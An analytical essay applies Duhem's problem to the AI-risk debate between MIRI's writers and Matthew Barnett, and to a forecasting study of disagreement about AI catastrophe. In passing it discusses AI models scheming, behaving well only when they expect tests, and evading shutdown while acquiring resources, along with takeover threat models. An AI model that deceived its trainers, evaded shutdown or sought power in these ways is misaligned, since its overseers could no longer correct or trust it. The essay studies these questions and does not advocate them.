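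Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and his colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger wrote for years about how hard it would be to give an AI human values. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model (a program that learns to predict text from many examples), which gave sensible answers to moral questions. Later that year Matthew Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this counted against MIRI's argument. The three replied that he had misunderstood it, because they had worried about what an AI would care about, not what it would know. Barnett did not put his objection in Duhem's terms, but the dispute has the form Duhem described. Something happened that a group of assumptions had made unlikely, and the two sides disagree about which assumption to blame.

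### What MIRI's writers said before GPT-4

In his essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a device that grants wishes literally. Someone whose mother is in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and the device throws her out of the building. The wisher could add that she must survive, but that would not distinguish a rescue that left her badly burned from a better one that left her unhurt. Yudkowsky concluded that a safe wish would have to contain all the judgements the wisher would make, and that there are a great many. He also thought that small omissions could ruin the result. A future designed without regard for boredom, for example, might consist of one excellent experience repeated for ever.

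Soares wrote in 2016 that "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." In a talk the following year he used the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. "I claim that as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic," he said. He explained that Mickey's objective function, the rule that gives each outcome a score, left out other things Mickey cared about. Suppose the score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise. A broom that is 99.9 per cent sure the cauldron is full can still raise its expected score by fetching more water, and the score includes no penalty for a flood.

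Soares separated choosing an AI's objective from making the AI pursue it. He thought the critical work was mostly in "designing an effective value learning process" and in connecting the AI's search for high-scoring actions to the resulting objective.

MIRI's 2017 technical agenda also covers both problems. It describes writing out the operators' full intentions in machine-readable form as "implausible if not impossible", even for simple tasks. But it adds that an AI clever enough to work out those intentions might not act on them, just as people use contraceptives although they know natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction. The designers would therefore have to deliberately build the AI to pursue the goals it understood.

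Bensinger's essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* explains how the two problems are connected. Programmers have to give the AI a goal at the start, when they understand human values imperfectly and the AI does not understand them at all. If the AI became superintelligent, it would understand those values very well, but it would still be pursuing the goal the programmers had written. Telling the early AI to adopt better values once it was clever enough would not solve this, because the programmers would have to write that instruction in code too, before the AI knew what "better" meant.

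### Barnett's objection and the replies

Barnett accepts that MIRI's writers never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. His objection concerns what they called value identification, which he takes to mean producing a function that people can consult and that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. An AI that understands human values privately does not provide such a function, since it might lie or say nothing. GPT-4 gives its judgements openly and usually does what a user means, even when the literal words allow something else. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as an adequate "human value function".

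He concludes that MIRI's writers named two difficulties, specifying human values and getting an AI to care about them, and that the first has turned out easier than they said. So he thinks they should consider the whole problem somewhat easier than before. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. Getting human values into an AI's preferences, he said, is "different from getting it into the AI's predictive model". In his account, the complexity of human wishes matters because engineers have no reliable way to shape an AI's preferences, and a complicated target is easier to miss. If they could install any single detail correctly 99 per cent of the time, they would get 100 independent details all right only 37 per cent of the time.

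A reader trying to summarise Barnett's side suggested that the target had become simple again, because a programmer could now write a short instruction to ask GPT what is good. Bensinger replied that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers is just as short, and that nobody thinks this would solve much. Another reader objected that a stranger on the phone would be slower than the AI and lack its information, whereas a language model built into the AI would have neither fault.

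That objection is sound, but an AI that searches for the plan its judge likes best is also searching for the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly gives top marks to one plan in 10,000. An AI that searches a million plans will find about 100 such mistakes, and some of them may suit its objective better than any good plan. A judge who is reliable in ordinary conversation might therefore be inadequate for a powerful AI. Barnett thinks MIRI's writers are inconsistent in demanding more than human moral judgement, since the 2007 essay was about judgements any ordinary person would make. He is probably right about the essay, but what Yudkowsky asked for in 2007 does not determine what a safe AI would need.

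Yudkowsky also thought that the way AI had progressed was mostly bad news. Engineers build language models by deep learning, in which a program adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output improves, and nobody can easily tell from those numbers how the model reaches an answer. He said the success of deep learning made him much less hopeful that the problem would be solved, though the central place of language models possibly made him slightly more hopeful. He also argued that people do not have the values he would want to give a superintelligence, such as willingness to accept correction, so a model could not learn them from human writing. A reader pointed out that people write about accepting correction all the time.

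Another commenter asked how anyone knows that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and has none of its own. Someone who says that a model "knows but does not care" should be able to describe what they would observe if it did care. The commenter's question is the most useful in the exchange because, without an answer, the distinction between knowing and caring that MIRI's argument depends on has no connection to evidence.

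### Which assumption each side gives up

Four hypotheses are enough to show where the sides differ. The table includes Barnett's wider views because in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* he expects AIs with their own goals to seek legal rights, take jobs and trade with people rather than overthrow institutions by force.

| Hypothesis | Barnett | Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger |
|---|---|---|
| Human values are too complex for a short rule. | Keeps it, but thinks it shows only that an AI must learn them | Keep it |
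| Nobody will have a usable judge of human values until AI is close to superintelligence. | Gives it up | Give up a forecast about language, but deny that their case rested on it |
| It is hard to make an AI pursue a goal, even one that it understands. | Leaves it open | Keep it as their main reason for worry |
| A powerful AI with the wrong goals will destroy humanity. | Doubts it | Keep it |

The evidence from GPT-4 bears most directly on the second hypothesis, where a prediction by MIRI's writers did fail. Bensinger's essay assumed that programmers would have to fix an AI's goal before it could understand them, but language models understood ordinary moral language while they were still weak enough for engineers to retrain. Barnett quotes one of Yudkowsky's colleagues as admitting that the two of them had not predicted that AI would handle language this well before it could match people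 in general science.

They did not invent a new assumption to absorb a bad result, which would have been the worst kind of rescue. The 2017 agenda already included the claim that an AI might understand a goal and not pursue it. But Barnett is also right that specifying values was one of the difficulties they had described. In later writing, Soares says he has long held that the "lion's share" of the problem is pointing a powerful AI at anything at all. This is hard to reconcile with his 2017 talk, which put value learning at the centre of the critical work.

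How much MIRI's writers should change their view after the failed prediction depends on how hard they had thought each part of the problem was. Suppose a good outcome requires people both to specify human values and to make the AI care about them. If someone gave the first part a 50 per cent chance and the second a 20 per cent chance, and the two were independent, the chance of a good outcome would be 10 per cent. Raising the first figure to 90 per cent after GPT-4 would bring the total to 18 per cent. For someone who had always given the first part a 95 per cent chance and now gives it 99, the total would rise only from 19 per cent to 19.8. Someone who agreed with Yudkowsky that deep learning makes the second part harder might cut its chance from 20 per cent to 10, which would leave the total at 9 per cent even with the first part at 90.

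All three would be reasoning correctly. Barnett's post cites no estimates that MIRI's writers made for the separate parts before GPT-4, so a reader has to infer from old essays how much weight each part carried. This makes Duhem's problem harder here than in Wiener's case, since Wiener had at least stated what he expected to see if Neumann was right.

The disagreement is about more than facts. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the premises of "doomers" and "boomers" into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. On this scheme, whether GPT-4 cares about anything is partly a definitional question, and no experiment will answer it until the two sides agree on what caring means. Whether training shapes an AI's goals precisely or only loosely is a causal question that experiments could help answer.

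### The charge that the argument is unfalsifiable

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) is a sharp reply. The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to speed up the automation of work, and they begin by noting that their critics expect the company's efforts to destroy the world. They treat the book as the closest thing to a standard case for doom, and complain that it lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect. Barnett has also objected elsewhere that MIRI's researchers rarely make novel predictions about what will happen before the catastrophe.

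The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations, but Duhem's problem means that applying this test to one hypothesis alone would be unfair. A fair version of the complaint is that the whole group of hypotheses implies nothing that people could observe until it is too late to matter.

This complaint is hard to reconcile with Barnett's 2023 objection. If GPT-4 was evidence against MIRI's argument, the argument was open to evidence. Both charges can hold only if the argument changed, so that an early version included a claim that failed and the surviving version includes none that could fail. Barnett can reasonably say this about the forecast of when AI would understand language. It is less clear that he can say it about the rest of the argument, because the hypothesis about caring has been part of it since before GPT-4.

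Barnett and his colleagues also attack the book's supporting assumptions, including its comparison of AI training with evolution, which selected people for reproducing but produced people who use contraception. They argue that evolution could select only whole genomes, while gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every parameter of the model directly. If they are right, training should control an AI's goals much more closely than evolution controlled ours. But finer control over a model's output is not the same as control over its reasons for producing it. A model that behaves well because it shares its trainers' aims may score the same in training as one that behaves well because it expects tests, and gradient descent adjusts parameters only according to the score.

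The two sides also interpret the same incidents differently. Yudkowsky and Soares see signs of alien drives in cases such as scheming by Anthropic's model Claude and antisemitic output from xAI's Grok, while Barnett and his colleagues see human-like failings. The second reading is plausible, since the models learned from human writing, but it is only partly reassuring, because people scheme too, and a schemer with human motives and far more than human ability could do a great deal of harm.

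The hardest disagreement to test is over what present success shows about the future. Mechanize's founders argue that engineers have made each generation of models safer, from GPT-1 to GPT-5, by finding and correcting faults. Defenders of the book accept that people can align weak models fairly well and are getting better at it, but they say the first AI strong enough to kill everyone would still be dangerous because nobody could learn from a mistake with it.

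On this view, both sides expect good behaviour now, so it is little evidence for either. That can be a reasonable position, but anyone who counts bad behaviour as evidence for MIRI's view must also count good behaviour as at least slight evidence against it. Suppose someone gives MIRI's view an 80 per cent chance, and thinks a new model is 90 per cent likely to behave well if MIRI is right and 99 per cent likely if Barnett is. A well-behaved model should then lower the 80 per cent to about 78, and a badly behaved one should raise it to about 98. If he says instead that good behaviour is equally likely on both views, then bad behaviour is too, and he can't count Claude's scheming in MIRI's favour.

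The same rule applies to the other side. Someone who counts well-behaved models as evidence for Barnett's view has to count badly behaved ones as evidence against it. They cannot call each bad incident human-like and keep the same estimate. Small shifts can also add up. Ten well-behaved models would lower the 80 per cent estimate to about 61 per cent if each were separate evidence, but successive models come from the same few companies and are trained in similar ways, so they are far from separate.

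People on both sides have named observations that would matter to them. One commenter on Barnett's post, who shared MIRI's view, wrote that current models do care about people's preferences in a way, and that the problem is to make powerful AIs care robustly. He said he would change his mind if engineers could make language models that nobody could trick into breaking their rules, without extra filters on inputs and outputs. Barnett described a household robot that someone might build between 2024 and 2029, which would clean a room well, break no vases, respect basic moral norms and let people switch it off. He thought this would mean that a substantial part of the problem was solved, but he doubted that everyone on LessWrong, the forum where he was writing, would admit it.

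These are real tests, but of different hypotheses. A model that resisted all trickery would be evidence that engineers can make an AI's values robust. The robot would show that they can specify a task well enough for a machine of limited power. Yudkowsky might accept that without changing any of his claims about superintelligence.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on the Mechanize essay by Barnett and colleagues objected that they would count only empirical evidence as an argument, and said that Yudkowsky had anticipated this move years earlier. The commenter has a point, since arguments from theory can be good, as Leverrier's was for Neptune. But Leverrier's argument for Vulcan had looked just as good, and only observation showed that Neptune existed and Vulcan did not.

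### Looking for evidence that both sides would accept

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tried to find out why thoughtful people disagree so much about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg also presented the study in the journal *Risk Analysis*, in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

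The study had 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics: nine "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events, and two experts. The other eleven were concerned about AI and came recommended by staff of the funder, Open Philanthropy, or by members of the effective altruism community. Each participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people would be alive or the world economy would produce less than a trillion dollars a year.

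Over eight weeks the participants read, argued online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The results were:

| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

Even this small movement did not come mainly from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to AI. Misunderstanding does not explain the gap very well either, because each group could state the other's best arguments much as that group did.

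The gap is larger than it looks in percentages. A sceptic's estimate of 0.1 per cent is odds of 1 to 999, and a concerned participant's estimate of 25 per cent is odds of 1 to 3. To move the sceptic to 25 per cent, the evidence would have to be 333 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The same evidence would move the concerned participant from 25 per cent to 99. Ivanova and Paternotte relied on shared evidence to bring scientists together, and it can eventually do so, but people who start this far apart would need a great deal of it.

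The participants and organisers proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates. Almost all of those they pursued would have an answer by 2030. The table gives the median forecasts for five of these cruxes.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
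| Developers try to disable or destroy a costly AI after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% | 0.2% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned side accept a solution in principle to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |

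The question expected to reduce disagreement most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that models could replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of two participants, under aliases: Blake, a sceptic who put the risk at 0.2 per cent, and Yael, who put it at 22.9. If evaluators found these abilities, Blake would rise only to 0.22 per cent and Yael to 30.5, widening the gap between them. If evaluators did not find them, Yael would fall to 19.4 per cent and Blake would barely move. Weighting the two results by their probability, the researchers expected the gap of 22.7 points to shrink by a little over one point, mostly because Yael would become less worried as years passed without the abilities appearing.

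This is a small result for eight weeks' work, but the mathematics of forecasting partly explains it. A consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later. A sceptic at 0.1 per cent cannot think there is more than a 10 per cent chance that she will ever reach 1 per cent, or her present estimate would already be higher. Sceptics this confident could not have expected the answer to any question about the next few years to change their estimates much.

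The crux also shows why a novel prediction may not settle the dispute. Even concerned participants disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. One would add ten points to his estimate, because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner than he thought. Another would be a little less worried, because it would mean that evaluators were good enough to catch the danger in time. A sceptic gave several reasons why the finding need not lead to disaster, including that models might barely have the abilities and that people would respond by strengthening safeguards. In Duhem's terms, they would agree about the observation but combine it with different auxiliary hypotheses.

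The wording leaves further room for argument. Copying oneself might mean starting a few more instances on rented computers, or it might mean breaking into secure computing centres and running there, which is much harder. If AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test, this would be evidence about their ability to acquire resources, but it would not show that they could replicate or survive an attempt to shut them down. The question about developers lists hacking as power-seeking behaviour, but it also requires that the developers then try to disable or destroy the system. Judges will need something like good sense to decide whether pausing or retraining it would count.

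The study's 2030 deadlines have not yet passed, but one forecast from an earlier tournament can be checked. In 2022 the same institute asked when an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters said 2035 and experts said 2030. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores. Both groups' dates were too late, the superforecasters' by more. This gives some reason to trust the experts' sense of how fast AI is improving. It is only weak evidence about whether a capable AI will care about people, the hypothesis MIRI's case now depends on.

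Rosenberg and colleagues found more agreement about the distant future. Both groups thought AI would very probably surpass people at most economically important mental work by 2100, with medians of 90 per cent for sceptics and 88 per cent for the concerned. They also gave similar chances, 30 and 40 per cent respectively, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes in the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. But the median sceptic expected AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

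They also reasoned differently. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, had led to the extinction of many others. Both starting points are sensible, but both are generalisations from past cases that may not resemble this one. Duhem had the same difficulty when he judged atomism by the history of physics.

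### What each reading of good sense advises

People who think of good sense as an intellectual virtue would look for impartial judges, but most well-informed people have a stake in the dispute. The founders of Mechanize run a business that would suffer if governments restricted AI. Yudkowsky and Soares have spent their careers warning about AI and are selling a book on the subject. The concerned participants in the 2023 study included AI safety researchers, many of whom presumably chose the work because they already thought the danger serious. Open Philanthropy paid for the study, helped recruit the concerned group, and was to supply the panel that would decide whether AI had caused a catastrophe.

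The superforecasters come closest to Duhem's impartial judge because they have little to gain from either answer and they have a track record. However, most of the evidence for their skill comes from political questions that resolved within two years, and nobody has had feedback on predictions about superintelligence. Several sceptics in the study acknowledged that long-range forecasts of this kind are unreliable or that the technical questions were outside their expertise. An observer therefore has to choose between people with less of a stake and people with more knowledge.

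An observer can still look at the disputants' conduct. Barnett quoted passages from MIRI's writers that counted against his own reading, and offered to bet on his forecast of what models would soon be able to do. Yudkowsky said which parts of recent progress he thought were good news and which he thought were bad. Since both sides showed signs of fairness, an observer cannot tell from their conduct which hypothesis to abandon.

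On Ivanova's reading, only later evidence such as a successful novel prediction can justify belief, and everyone should hold their opinions provisionally until it comes. This works well when waiting does no harm, as it would have if astronomers had spent another ten years looking for Vulcan. But MIRI's most distinctive prediction is that a superintelligence will kill everyone, and nobody would be left to use the confirmation. Following this advice therefore requires predictions that can be tested earlier and on which the theories disagree, and both sides have supplied only a few.

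Without settling what caring means, each side could write down, before a company releases a new model, how often it expects the model to deceive its users or resist correction on a fixed set of tests, and whether that rate will rise or fall as models become more capable. If Barnett is right that engineers learn from each generation, the rate should generally fall, even on tests the engineers have not seen. If MIRI is right that present methods shape preferences only superficially, success on familiar tests should carry over poorly to unfamiliar ones. The results would show which side was having to make more and more repairs to its theory, which is how we recognise Duhem's tottering building, though they would not conclusively refute either theory.

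On Shaw's reading, good sense has authority only once a trained community has pursued a theory for long enough and agrees about it, so the advice that follows is to wait for agreement. None of these conditions is met for AI risk at present. The 2023 study also shows that agreement would be hard to reach, because each group would be swayed mainly by people like itself. The most informative question for sceptics was whether superforecasters would change their minds, and for concerned participants it was whether respected alignment researchers would. If the researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would go from 25 per cent to 6, and the median sceptic would not move.

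Agreement within either group is also weak evidence, because its members may not have judged independently. The concerned participants came largely through recommendations from one funder and one community, and the superforecasters had already worked together in the 2022 tournament.

Distinguishing between accepting a theory and acting on it is more useful in practice. One sceptic in the study said that the policy response should be the same for a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying as for a 25 per cent chance, because both are "too damn high". People who disagree about the risk can agree on some measures, but not on all. Suppose that a safety measure would halve the risk. It would remove ten percentage points for someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent, but only 0.06 of a point for someone who puts it at 0.12 per cent. Both would accept a measure such as careful testing before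 release if they judged its drawbacks equivalent to a hundredth of a point of risk. If they judged the drawbacks equivalent to a full point, as they might for a long halt to AI development, only the first would accept it. To agree on measures with drawbacks that large, the two sides have to settle how likely the catastrophe is, and neither has yet found evidence that the other would accept.
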